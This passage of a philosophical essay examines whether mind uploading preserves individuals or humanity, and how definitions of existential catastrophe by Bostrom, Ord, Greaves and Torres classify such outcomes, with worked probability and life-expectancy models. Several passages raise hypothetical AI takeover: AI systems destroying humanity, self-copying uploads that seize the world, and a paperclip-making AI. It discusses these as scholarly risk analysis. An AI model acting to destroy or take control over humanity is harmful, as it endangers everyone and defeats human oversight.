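Sauchelli also allows that humanity could outlast individual people. If consciousness and the right mental continuities don't require biology, he writes, AI systems that had them might count as some of us. He imagines a pandemic that kills every *Homo sapiens*, through no fault of the AI systems, and leaves those systems alone on Earth. All the people alive before the pandemic would be dead, yet some of "us" would survive. He doubts that this could happen with present AI systems, because he is not convinced that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness we have.

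His reason for the assumption, that we care about the survival of humanity because it is ours, also seems to use the word "our" too broadly. Finneron-Burns discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's claim that extinction would destroy "our potential". She was forty at the time, could expect about 43 more years, and did not plan to make any scientific discoveries or sing at the Royal Opera House. Ord's "our" includes her, but hardly any of the potential he has in mind belongs to her or to anyone else now alive.

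In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that, in a specific sense, the survival of humanity matters more to us than our own. He may be wrong, but we can understand his comparison only because the two kinds of survival are different.

### Persons and nations

Parfit's comparison of persons with nations gives a better idea of how the two questions are related. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) holds that the survival of a nation involves only certain continuities, such as those of a people and a political system. The Norman Conquest weakened these continuities in England. After 1066 there was a new, French-speaking king and nobility, while most villagers went on ploughing the same fields. Parfit thinks that once we know how far the continuities were weakened, there is nothing more to know about whether a nation ceased to exist.

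Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, draws on Hume's comparison of the soul to a republic or commonwealth. A nation's existence just involves its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. On Parfit's view, a person's existence likewise just involves a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events. He also describes a club that stops meeting and whose former members, years later, form a club with the same name and rules. If no rule covers the case and the members have no opinion about it, nothing makes it true that this is the old club or a new one. Parfit calls the question of whether it is the same club empty, because we can know everything that happened without answering it. In *Personal Identity*, he remarks that nobody thinks the question "Is it the same nation?" must always have an answer, and he argues that most people are mistaken in thinking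 that the same question about persons must.

He uses nations to make a point about persons, but nations are even more like humanity, because members of both come and go. If he is right, the questions about the schoolteacher and about humanity are both questions of whether enough of certain continuities hold. These continuities come in degrees, so either question could be empty.

A person's continuities, however, link the states of one mind, while a nation's link many people to one another, and either kind can hold without the other. Everyone who was a French citizen in 1850 has died, but France is still the same nation. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of 1992, but its roughly 15 million citizens lived on in two new countries.

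Someone can also accept what Parfit says about nations and reject what he says about persons. A believer in souls might think the schoolteacher either survives or doesn't, with no cases in between, and still regard humanity's survival as a matter of degree. An animalist could point out, as Parfit does, that nations are not organisms, and argue that the death of an animal is not open to interpretation the way the end of a nation is.

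For humanity, the comparison suggests a way around some of the disputes. Parfit notes that we sometimes divide the history of England into successive nations, such as Anglo-Saxon, medieval and post-imperial England. Historians among the emulations might similarly write of biological humanity and emulated humanity. People who disagreed about whether humanity had survived uploading could accept this division and agree about everything that had happened, though they might still disagree about how much had been worth keeping.

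### Putting numbers on the answers

Whether existing people survive and whether humanity survives can have different answers, but the answers can still be correlated because some facts bear on both. Suppose, for illustration, that someone's credence, or degree of confidence from 0 to 1, that the emulations would be conscious is 0.6. Given that they are conscious, her credence is 0.5 that existing people survive and 0.8 that humanity does, and she treats these as independent, so learning either one would not change her credence in the other. If the emulations aren't conscious, she thinks neither survives.

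Her credence that both survive is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. Her credence that only humanity survives is also 0.24, because she gives the same 0.5 to individuals not surviving. Her credence that only individuals survive is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06. Neither survives if the emulations are not conscious (0.4), or if they are conscious but both kinds of survival fail (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06), so her credence that neither survives is 0.46.

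| | Humanity survives | Humanity does not survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals survive | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Individuals do not survive | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

If the two answers were independent overall, her credence that both survive would be 0.30 × 0.48 = 0.144, well below 0.24. If she learned that the individuals had survived, her credence that humanity had survived should rise from 0.48 to 0.8. If she learned that they had not, it should fall to 0.24 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.34. Neither discovery would affect humanity directly, but each would be evidence about whether the emulations are conscious. The answers are still distinct, since she gives 0.30 to outcomes in which only one kind of survival occurs.

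The correlation depends on her belief that humanity could not survive without consciousness. If she instead took humanity to be a culture and gave it a 0.8 chance of surviving whether or not the emulations were conscious, the correlation would disappear. Learning what had happened to the individuals would not change her estimate of humanity's chances.

For many people, though, it would be stronger than in the table. Someone drawn to animalism is probably also drawn to the view that humanity is a species, so her answers would tend to agree even if she were certain that emulations were conscious. In the extreme case, "humanity" refers only to the people now alive. Then 0.5 and 0.8 would be credences in the same thing, so she would have to choose one number. If she chose 0.5, her credence would be 0.30 that both survive, 0.70 that neither does, and 0 that only one does.

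## What existential risk definitions require to survive

People who warn of existential risk often don't make clear whether they fear for the schoolteacher, her species or something broader. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* explains that, in the colloquial sense, an existential risk is a risk that *Homo sapiens* will disappear entirely and forever. In the reference case, this has happened once the clinics scan the last person, even if all 8 billion people are alive and well on the clinics' computers. Philosophers define an existential risk as a risk of an existential catastrophe. They mostly define such a catastrophe more broadly than the disappearance of the species, and under these definitions the reference case may not be one at all.

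### Earth-originating intelligent life

The term "existential risk" comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which calls a risk existential if the event it threatens "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) revises the definition to a risk that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic ...".

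Extinction is premature if it comes before technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have. Without this qualification, every possible future would end in existential catastrophe, since Greaves points out that nothing can outlast the heat death of the universe. Bostrom counts life as intelligent if it can develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. This excludes chimpanzees but includes the emulations in the reference case, which, like us, originate on Earth.

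Bostrom uses "humanity" as another name for Earth-originating intelligent life. He sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". If our descendants changed themselves so much that they could not have interbred with us, this need not be a catastrophe. He adds that permanently ruling out such a change might itself be one.

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom also describes an upload as a mind that has moved from a brain to a computer, and he writes that successful uploading would preserve the mind's "memories, skills, values, and consciousness". The list does not mention whether the schoolteacher herself survives. His talk of transferring a mind suggests that he thinks she would, but his definition of existential risk does not depend on it. If her emulation were a different person with the same memories, skills, values and consciousness, the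 world would contain just as much intelligent life, with just as much potential.

Bostrom's 2013 paper divides existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity may go extinct before reaching technological maturity, or it may survive but never reach it, which he calls permanent stagnation. It may also reach maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way, or reach it well and later ruin its prospects. One of his examples of a flawed realization resembles a version of the reference case. In it, machines built without consciousness replace biological intelligence, creating a rich and capable civilisation that arguably contains nobody who can enjoy its wealth.

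### Humanity's potential

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A post for the research group Convergence Analysis quotes his explanation that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and can decide to do what is best. He intends "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

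The emulations would presumably respond to moral reasons no better or worse than the people they came from. If a colleague could talk the schoolteacher out of an unfair punishment, he could talk her emulation out of it too. So under Ord's definition, humanity could continue in the emulations, and again it doesn't matter whether the people in the computers are the same people who went to the clinics.

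Convergence Analysis prefers the term "humanity or its descendants" to "Earth-originating intelligent life" because another intelligent species might evolve here after we are gone. If we died out and raccoons developed science fifty million years later, they would be Earth-originating intelligent life, but their achievements would not be part of humanity's future. The word "descendants", however, might exclude minds that engineers designed from scratch. Ord's phrase is looser, since we can give rise to something that does not descend from us.

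### Lost expected value

Greaves considers several definitions, beginning with "the extinction of the human species". She rejects it because every species ends some day and because she thinks suitable successors could replace us without a catastrophe. Her improved version is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Under this definition, the survival of unconscious emulations would not be enough, however intelligent they were. The survival of unconscious intelligent machines alongside sentient dogs would not be enough either, because no creature would be both intelligent and sentient.

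She considers this the best definition in terms of extinction, but it leaves out disasters that have survivors, such as a global dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. She therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". "Humanity" here is short for Earth-originating intelligent sentient life. The expected value of the future is the average value of all the ways it might go, weighted by their probability.

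To apply this to uploading, let *N* be the expected value of the future if nobody uploads, *S* its expected value if the clinics scan everyone, and *X* its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. Then

fraction lost = (*N* − *S*) ÷ (*N* − *X*).

Value is measured relative to painless extinction because scales of value have no natural zero. Uploading is an existential catastrophe if more than some threshold fraction of this value is permanently lost. Greaves thinks that a threshold of either 90% or 50% would be reasonable, and that a vague concept should have a vague definition.

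Greaves also wants the definition to pick out events that cause a loss, not events that reveal one. Suppose that five years into the scanning, a scientist proves that emulations are not conscious. The proof would sharply lower everyone's estimate of the future's value, but it would harm nobody and might save the 4 billion people still waiting to be scanned. On Greaves's preferred definition, the scanning is the catastrophe, not the proof. She gets this result by starting with the probabilities that the evidence supports and asking how they would change if the event occurred, holding fixed whatever the event could not have affected.

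Greaves argues that definitions in terms of "potential", properly understood, amount to definitions in terms of expected value. If potential meant the best future that remained possible, hardly anything could destroy it, because some tiny chance of recovery nearly always remains. A catastrophe instead reduces the probability of good futures, and expected value reflects that reduction.

### Destruction and three kinds of extinction

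*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2025) uses a simpler condition, that AI does not destroy humanity. It analyses an argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if AI never becomes that powerful, if its goals keep it from destroying us, or if we can detect and disable the systems that would. The paper estimates P(doom), the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Svarc's commentary, *Defending Alignment*, observes that the paper seems to use "existential risk" and AI destroying humanity interchangeably, and that it restricts its analysis to the next few thousand years.

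On this account humanity has to survive, so whether a future of emulations counts as survival depends on what "humanity" means. P(doom) also covers only catastrophes caused by AI. If human doctors ran the scanning clinics and the scans killed everyone, those deaths would not count towards it.

Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes several kinds of extinction, three of which matter here. Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction occurs if it dies out and leaves no successors. Normative extinction occurs if it leaves successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor. So if an AI killed everyone and then made nothing but paperclips, its existence would prevent final extinction, though most people would call the result normative extinction.

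According to Torres, transhumanists and the members of several related movements fear only final and normative extinction. Many of them would welcome terminal extinction if the right successors took over. Emulations count as successors on any theory of personal identity, so if the schoolteacher survives uploading, she becomes one of her species' successors.

### Verdicts on the four outcomes

The table shows whether each of the four combinations of individual and collective survival meets each definition. The answers are based on three assumptions: an emulated civilisation would have prospects as good as ours, the solitary emulations never meet again, and the unconscious ones never create anyone conscious.

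| Definition | Everyone survives and civilisation continues | Everyone survives in permanent solitude | Scanning kills everyone and the emulations carry on | The emulations are not conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2002: intelligent life annihilated or its potential curtailed | No | Probably, through lost potential | No | Yes, through lost potential |
| Bostrom 2013: premature extinction or lost potential for desirable development | No | Yes, as permanent stagnation | No | Yes, as a flawed realization |
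| Ord 2020: humanity's long-term potential destroyed | No | Probably | No | Yes, if value requires consciousness |
| Greaves, rejected: the human species extinct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Greaves, improved: intelligent, sentient life prematurely extinct | No | No | No | Yes |
| Greaves, preferred: a large fraction of expected value lost | No | Probably | No, if all lives count equally | Yes |
| Cappelen and colleagues: humanity destroyed, leaving aside the cause | No | Yes, if humanity is something people do together | No, unless humanity is a species | Yes, if humanity requires consciousness |
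| Torres: terminal extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Torres: final extinction | No | No | No | No |
| Torres: normative extinction | No | Yes, if successors ought to share a life | No | Yes, if successors ought to be conscious |

Everyone lives in the first of these outcomes and everyone dies in the third, but the columns for the two match in every row if we keep to one meaning of "humanity" and count all lives equally. So individual survival isn't necessary to avoid existential catastrophe under any of these definitions. Under several, it isn't sufficient either, because they count the situation of the solitary emulations as an existential catastrophe even though all of them survive.

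The definitions that refer to *Homo sapiens* also don't depend on whether existing people survive. They count scanning as extinction whether it kills everyone or nobody. If a plague killed all 8 billion people and machines then raised a new generation from frozen embryos, the species would still exist, so there would be no terminal extinction, even though nobody now alive would be left.

Some of the verdicts could change with the details. If value depends only on happy life-years, solitude might not be a catastrophe on the preferred definition. Eight billion happy people living alone would each need to live 1.25 million years to reach 10¹⁶ life-years, which might be possible for software. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, their situation would probably still count as permanent stagnation, since people who never meet are unlikely to develop technology to its limits.

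Greaves notes that a takeover by AI without feelings need not be an existential catastrophe if that AI later creates large numbers of beings with good lives. Unconscious emulations might do this by rebuilding biological humans from stored genomes after a thousand years. Bostrom describes a delay of several million years as brief, and on that scale a thousand-year gap would hardly matter. But on Greaves's definition in terms of intelligent, sentient life, that life would already have gone extinct when the last person was scanned.

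None of the four outcomes is a final extinction, because each leaves emulations behind. A final extinction would take something like the fire that destroys every computer and file.

### How individual survival can still count

None of the definitions mentions individual survival, but it can still matter if "humanity" means the particular people now alive. On that reading, if uploading kills them, it destroys humanity and all its potential. Bostrom and Ord exclude this reading by stipulating that "humanity" covers more than us. The reading would also make an existential catastrophe almost certain even without uploading, because everyone now alive will eventually die.

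A definition of existential risk can more easily include individual survival through a theory of value. In 2002, Bostrom discussed "shrieks", futures that reach some form of posthumanity but realise only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. He writes that, because many of us want very much not to die, one could argue that a desirable posthuman world would contain as many as possible of the people alive now. In that case, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost all of us would miss it unless life extension or frozen storage saved us. He calls the question of whether to define "desirable" this way a profound problem about value and leaves it unresolved.

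Uploading makes the problem more acute. If we define "desirable" by reference to existing people, an eighty-year delay could be an existential catastrophe if uploading preserves them, and hurrying could be one if uploading kills them. Two people could agree on Bostrom's definition, on everything the scanners do and on the importance of existing people, and still disagree about whether to allow or ban uploading, because one of them is an animalist, who believes that people are biological organisms and so don't survive as uploads.

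Bostrom's 2013 paper avoids the problem by assuming, for simplicity, that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. He adds that even someone who cares only about particular people should focus on the very long term, because software minds have potentially unlimited lifespans. But this applies to people alive today only if they can become software minds or live long enough by other means.

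### Forty years each

Some round numbers illustrate how much depends on the theory of value. Suppose that uploading is death and that each of the 8 billion people alive loses 40 years of life, for a total of 8 × 10⁹ × 40 = 3.2 × 10¹¹ life-years. Suppose also that the emulated future holds 10¹⁶ life-years, and that a future without uploading would hold the same number plus the 3.2 × 10¹¹ that existing people would have lived.

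If all life-years count equally, uploading loses 3.2 × 10¹¹ of slightly more than 10¹⁶ life-years, or 0.0032% of the value. This is far from either of Greaves's thresholds. The 10¹⁶ figure is also modest. Bostrom's most cautious estimate assumes a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or 10¹⁸ life-years, which would reduce the loss to 0.000032%. His estimate for a future of emulations spread across the universe is at least 10⁵⁴ life-years.

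If only existing people count, the 10¹⁶ life-years are excluded from the calculation. The future is then worth 3.2 × 10¹¹ life-years without uploading and zero with uploading that kills everyone. Such uploading is therefore exactly as bad as immediate painless extinction, the baseline in Greaves's formula, even if the emulations are happy for a billion years.

Most people's views probably lie between these extremes. Suppose a year of life counts *w* times as much if it belongs to someone who already exists. Uploading then loses half the value only if *w* is at least 10¹⁶ ÷ (3.2 × 10¹¹), or 31,250. Someone who valued a year of the schoolteacher's life a thousand times as much as a year of a future person's would still have to conclude that her death, and everyone else's, was not an existential catastrophe.

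Even a weight of 31,250 might not be enough, because Greaves requires the loss to be permanent. She adds this condition to exclude cases such as a sadist who tortures an astronomical number of people during one century, after which life returns to normal. Existing people's loss of 40 years each is similarly concentrated in time. After the point when they would have died anyway, the rest of the future is as valuable as it would have been without uploading. The loss could also be called permanent in the sense that it will always be true that uploading caused a loss of that size, and Greaves acknowledges both readings.

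Doubt about personal identity also changes the calculation. Suppose that only existing people count, that uploading has a one-in-four chance of preserving them, and that, if preserved, they would live the same 40 years they would have lived without uploading. The expected loss is then 75%, which is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 90%. If emulations could expect to live 160 years, the expected loss would be zero. If they could expect to live a thousand years, uploading would be a large expected gain for existing people, even though they would probably all die.

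Bostrom suggests that doubt about an outcome's value can be enough to make it an existential risk. Even if we know exactly what will happen, we can call it an existential risk if we reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, and this holds even if the outcome would in fact be fine. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes, where we would still risk choosing badly. By this reasoning, uploading everyone could be an existential *risk* as long as we took seriously the possibility that the survival of existing people was a large part of what made a future desirable.

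### Why killing everyone may not be enough

An event could kill every person on Earth without being an existential catastrophe, absurd as that sounds. Ageing also kills everyone, and it caused a problem for Bostrom's original classification of risks. In 2002 Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and defined existential risks as those that were both global and terminal. Ageing is both, so it would count as an existential risk.

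Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, reports that ageing prompted Bostrom to expand the classification. Ageing affects every individual, but the population goes on. In the 2013 version, a risk has global scope if it affects all or much of the present population. It has pan-generational scope if it affects all or almost all future generations, and only pan-generational risks can be existential.

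A deadly scan would kill existing people within ten years. Ageing would kill nearly all of them within a century anyway, but the scan is far worse for them because it takes decades of life from most and nearly all of life from the youngest. However many die, though, the harm falls on one generation. The next generation lives on computers and, by assumption, has as good a future as it would have had otherwise.

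A nuclear war that killed all 8 billion people would kill no more people than the scan. The only difference is that no emulations would follow. Bostrom writes that existential catastrophes matter primarily because they "would destroy the future". The deaths in such a war would be part of what destroyed the future, but on his simplified theory of value they would be a very small part of the loss.

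### Whether the definitions are at fault

One could conclude from this that the definitions are wrong, and Torres argues along these lines with a story about a single upload. Engineers upload the mind of a religious extremist, who makes many copies of himself. The copies become far more intelligent than we are but keep his beliefs, and they destroy humanity. They then invent advanced technologies, settle the universe and live happily from then on. Earth-originating intelligent life is flourishing, so by Bostrom's definition no existential catastrophe has occurred. Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction.

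Bostrom's 2002 list of shrieks offers a partial answer. It includes an upload that enhances itself, takes over the world and remakes it to suit its own preferences. He counts this as an existential catastrophe because such a world would realise only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. The same might be true of a universe full of extremists, and Torres concedes in a note that the example assumes a transhumanist idea of potential. But suppose the copies come to regret the killing, abandon their beliefs and build a civilisation as good and as varied as any we could have built. The answer then fails, and the definition classifies the murder of 8 billion people as something less than an existential catastrophe.

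Defining the term by the extinction of our species would fix this, but it creates what Torres calls the Problem of Good Extinction. If we evolved over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species, that would count as an existential catastrophe. Torres tentatively proposes to avoid both problems by specifying who has to be affected: "either our current population or any future population that we care about". This is the only definition considered here that mentions existing people. But it still requires harm that extends across generations, so it is unclear whether a deadly scan would qualify. It also makes the verdict depend on our attitudes. If everyone were enthusiastic about uploading, that alone might stop everyone's death from counting as an existential catastrophe.

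Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the whole approach. They find Bostrom's later definition, Ord's definition and the definition by lost expected value all "fixated on future value". Under these definitions, the tragedy is the loss of value or potential, not the suffering or loss of existing humans. They trace this focus to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism, the view that the best choices are those with the best effects on the very long-run future. They argue that few people hold all three views, so it is undemocratic to base the study of risks to everyone on them.

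In one of their examples, which is especially awkward for Bostrom, humanity decides against uploading and lives fairly and sustainably for the next billion years without major technological progress. By his 2013 definition, this is permanent stagnation and therefore an existential catastrophe, even though by his own arithmetic it could contain 10¹⁶ human lives. Uploading that killed everyone would not be an existential catastrophe, provided the emulations did well. It is hard to believe that a term that covers the first outcome but not the second identifies the outcomes we should most want to avoid.

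Defenders can reply that "existential" is meant to mark the loss of the future, not to measure wrongness, and that a crime can be monstrous without causing that loss. Similarly, whether a language is extinct doesn't show whether its speakers were wronged. A language may die out because its speakers' children prefer another one, and it may survive the murder of most of its speakers.

Bostrom supports this reply by writing that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, since it might prevent a worse one. Convergence Analysis likewise accepts that, in theory, an existential catastrophe might not be bad at all. Greaves has some sympathy with people who dislike the word "existential" for events that leave plenty of people in existence, but she thinks their complaint is a reason to change the word, not to drop the concept.

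The reply is right about definitions, but people also use these definitions to set priorities. Bostrom's proposed rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A future in which the clinics kill everyone and the emulations thrive would then count as an OK outcome. Bostrom restricts the rule to action out of impersonal concern for humankind and says there are other moral ends. But someone who followed the rule and forgot these limits would have no reason to check whether uploading killed people.

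The word also misleads the public. Cremer and Kemp report that the media repeatedly mistake Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe for an estimate of the chance of extinction. In 2023, prominent AI scientists and executives signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Torres argues that some of the signatories would not mind if *Homo sapiens* disappeared, as long as suitable successors replaced it. People who supported the statement to protect their children might reasonably feel that they should have been told this.

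Cremer and Kemp recommend separating four inquiries that current definitions combine. Two are ethical and concern how bad human extinction would be and which forms of society are good. The other two, which they think can be studied scientifically, concern how likely global catastrophes are and how likely human extinction is. Researchers already use the term "global catastrophic risk" for events that would kill a large share of the world's population, such as 10%. A scan that killed everyone would be the largest such catastrophe possible, whatever happened afterwards.

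This proposal would keep the deaths of 8 billion people from being treated as negligible. It works less well for uploading than for asteroids, though, because with uploading the supposedly scientific questions are also philosophical. Nobody could count the clinics' victims without a theory of personal identity, or tell whether humans had gone extinct without deciding whether an emulation is human.

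## Moral views that put existing people first

Under most definitions of existential catastrophe, whether uploading counts as one does not depend on whether the schoolteacher survives it. On some moral views, though, nearly all that matters is whether she and the other 8 billion people survive. Gustafsson and Kosonen's *Prudential Longtermism* describes a person-affecting view as one on which an outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone.

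This view leaves out most future people, because almost everything we do affects who will exist later. If a new clinic holds up the traffic and a couple get home late, they may conceive a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. Philosophers dispute whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. If it can't, the clinic can't have made this child better off, because without it she would never have existed. We can then benefit only people who already exist, and perhaps a few who will exist soon whatever we do.

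The view appeals to people because it explains why a couple who could have a happy child do nothing wrong by staying childless. Their choice is worse for no one who exists. According to *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, such views typically imply that, all else equal, we are never required to create extra people. The couple's choice is harder to justify on impersonal views, which hold that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone in particular.

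Some versions are asymmetrical, holding that creating a happy person doesn't make the world better but creating a miserable one makes it worse. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that these versions may still give great weight to the far future, since it might contain a lot of misery.

### Why individual survival decides the case

Whether these views favor opening the clinics depends on which theory of personal identity is correct. If uploading preserves people, the 8 billion who went to the clinics live on as the first emulations, and their long lives count in full. If uploading kills them, the clinics cause 8 billion deaths, and the emulations' happiness gives us no reason to open the clinics.

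In this calculation, humanity's survival matters only for its effects on people who already exist. For example, growing old in a collapsing society would be bad for the schoolteacher. But if everyone now alive lived a full and happy life and no one came after them, there would be nothing to regret on a strict person-affecting view, unless the lack of successors made those lives worse.

Someone who agrees with Parfit that identity is not what matters can still hold a person-affecting view. Gustafsson and Kosonen think the more pressing question about uploading is whether a person and her emulation stand in whatever relation matters in survival. If they do, the emulation's happiness counts for her even if the emulation is not strictly her. The phrase "preserves the person" can cover this possibility too.

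### Bostrom's surgery patient

Bostrom is best known for his work on the value of the far future, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. He asks when they should want developers to launch superintelligence, roughly AI that far surpasses human abilities. He thinks developing AI is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, to which critics often compare it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared our aims might cure ageing and most diseases.

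In his simplest model, people choose between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, they have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy is then about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Where *p* is the probability of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

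(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *p* is below about 97%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the threshold at 98.6% if life after the launch is also twice as good, and at 99.7% if it is ten times as good. But if the launch extends life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold falls to 33.3%. The high threshold therefore comes mainly from the assumption that medicine would stop ageing.

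Bostrom leaves the impersonal perspective for future work. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, including aliens, theology, infinite ethics and digital minds with moral status. He mentions uploading twice in the main text, first to say that his argument doesn't require it. Later he calls the figure of 1,400 years conservative, partly because it leaves out uploading with backup copies, which could allow far longer lives. He adds that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

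### When uploading is the only way to live longer

Bostrom's patients keep their bodies, so his model can ignore personal identity. Suppose instead that even a superintelligence can't stop ageing, and that people can live for 1,400 years only by uploading destructively. Bostrom doesn't consider this case, but extending his model to it takes only one more term. Let *q* be someone's credence that uploading preserves the person, and suppose that everyone uploads immediately after a successful launch. Going ahead then increases her life expectancy only if

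*q*(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

or equivalently if *p* < 1 − 1 ÷ (35*q*).

Gustafsson and Kosonen similarly weight the benefits of anti-ageing medicine by a person's credence that it will work for her. They assume that she has 50 years left without it and about 770 with it. If her credence is above 8%, most of her expected years lie more than a century ahead.

Doubts about identity also affect how long to wait. In one of Bostrom's later models, safety research makes the launch less risky each year, but people continue to die while they wait. Let *m₀* be the present annual death rate (1/40), *m₁* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p₀* the initial risk and *r* the rate at which that risk declines. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

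*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) ÷ (*m₀* − *m₁*)].

If uploading is the only way to live longer, this formula uses *m₁* ÷ *q* instead of *m₁*. The table shows the results for several values of *q*. The delays are based on a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year.

| Credence *q* that uploading preserves the person | Highest risk *p* worth taking | Best delay |
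|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 9.4 years |
| 0.5 | 94.3% | 9.7 years |
| 0.25 | 88.6% | 10.2 years |
| 0.1 | 71.4% | 12.3 years |
| 0.05 | 42.9% | 17.1 years |
| Below about 0.029 | None | Never launch |

Even someone who thinks uploading is as likely to kill her as to preserve her should accept nearly the same risk as someone who is sure it would preserve her. Since 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40, she needs only one chance in 35 of surviving both the launch and the scan. A committed animalist who is 97% sure that the scan would kill her should go ahead if the launch is safe enough. Most people would refuse, which suggests that they don't value their lives simply by expected length.

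The required credence also depends on age. An eighty-year-old with ten years left gains from a safe launch if his *q* is above 0.7%, while a child with seventy years left needs a *q* above 5%. Bostrom observes that the old and the sick generally have more reason to want an early launch, and the same is true of uploading.

Waiting makes the launch safer but does less to reduce doubts about identity, which no trial could settle. It might still help if it gave engineers time to develop gradual replacement, which a person would survive under more theories of identity.

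The formula may also overstate the harm of delay, because it counts everyone who dies before the launch as lost. Hospitals could preserve the brains of the dying for later scanning. If uploading preserves people, many of those who died during the delay might then wake up. So someone who has a high *q* and expects brain preservation to work has less reason to hurry. Someone who thinks a person needs the same living brain to survive could hope only for the revival of the preserved brain itself, which is the aim of cryonics.

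### What a thousand extra years are worth

These figures assume that the thousandth year of a life is worth as much as the first. Bostrom relaxes this in two ways, and both matter more when *q* is low. In one, each additional year adds less value than the one before. If value diminishes at the rate he takes from health economics, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much, so *q* has to exceed about 7% even if the launch is perfectly safe.

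In another version, people discount the future by 3% a year because they care less about what happens later. A person with a constant annual death rate *m* can then expect 1 ÷ (*m* + 0.03) discounted years of life. That is about 18 years without the launch and about 33 with it, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much. The highest tolerable risk drops from 97% to 44%. If the years come only through uploading, *q* must exceed 56%, and someone with a 50% chance of surviving the scan should refuse it however safe the launch is.

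Psychological theories give uploading its best chance of preserving the person, but they provide a further reason to count distant years for less. Gustafsson and Kosonen consider a view on which our concern for a future self weakens as the psychological links to it weaken. Suppose the schoolteacher's emulation keeps 99% of her psychology from each year to the next. The first year counts for 0.99 of a full year, the second for 0.99², and so on. However long the emulation runs, its years are worth no more to her now, in total, than 99 full years.

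If her biological life would change at the same rate, her remaining 40 years would be worth about 33. She should then choose a safe upload only if her *q* is above 33%. This assumes that each link in the chain reduces her concern for what follows. If an unbroken chain is enough, however much she changes, the 1,400 years keep their full value. But people who accept uploading because it preserves their memories and character should also care how quickly a very long life would replace both.

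The discussion so far has treated death as the worst possible result, but an emulation might spend centuries in misery, unable to die because someone kept restoring it from backups. The more confident someone is that uploading preserves her, the more reason she has to fear this for herself. If the misery were bad enough, even a small chance of it could outweigh a much larger chance of a pleasant life.

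### Extra copies

The reference case starts with one emulation per person, but the emulations could copy themselves the next day. Gustafsson and Kosonen compare two prospects for someone about to upload. In the first, one emulation of her runs for four happy years. In the second, two emulations run for three equally happy years each. The second prospect is better if we add up the years of everyone to whom she stands in the relation that matters, which gives six years instead of four, but worse if we treat branching as a fair lottery between the branches, since each branch lasts only three years.

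One argument for adding emulations starts with a person who has a single emulation that runs for four years. Also running a second emulation for one happy year can't make things worse for her, since the first still gives her everything it did before. If both instead run for three years, the second gains two years while the first loses one, so the total is higher. On this argument, two emulations with three years each are therefore better for her than one with four.

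If this is right, the best future for the schoolteacher might contain billions of emulations descended from her. Reflective Disequilibrium's *person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion. If emulations created by branching count as continuations of people who already exist, the far future can matter as much on a person-affecting view as on an impersonal one. But if branching is death, as Parfit's uniqueness condition for identity implies, copying does little to make the far future matter more on a person-affecting view.

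*A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* uses such cases to pose a dilemma. Either person-affecting views lose their apparent advantages and face versions of the problems that trouble impersonal views, or they are not very person-affecting. The additive approach seems to lead to the first outcome. The schoolteacher would have reason to fill the universe with her own emulations, even if their lives were only just worth living, because enough of them would add up to more than any single excellent life. People often adopt a person-affecting view to avoid this sort of conclusion about whole populations.

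### Replacement by AI

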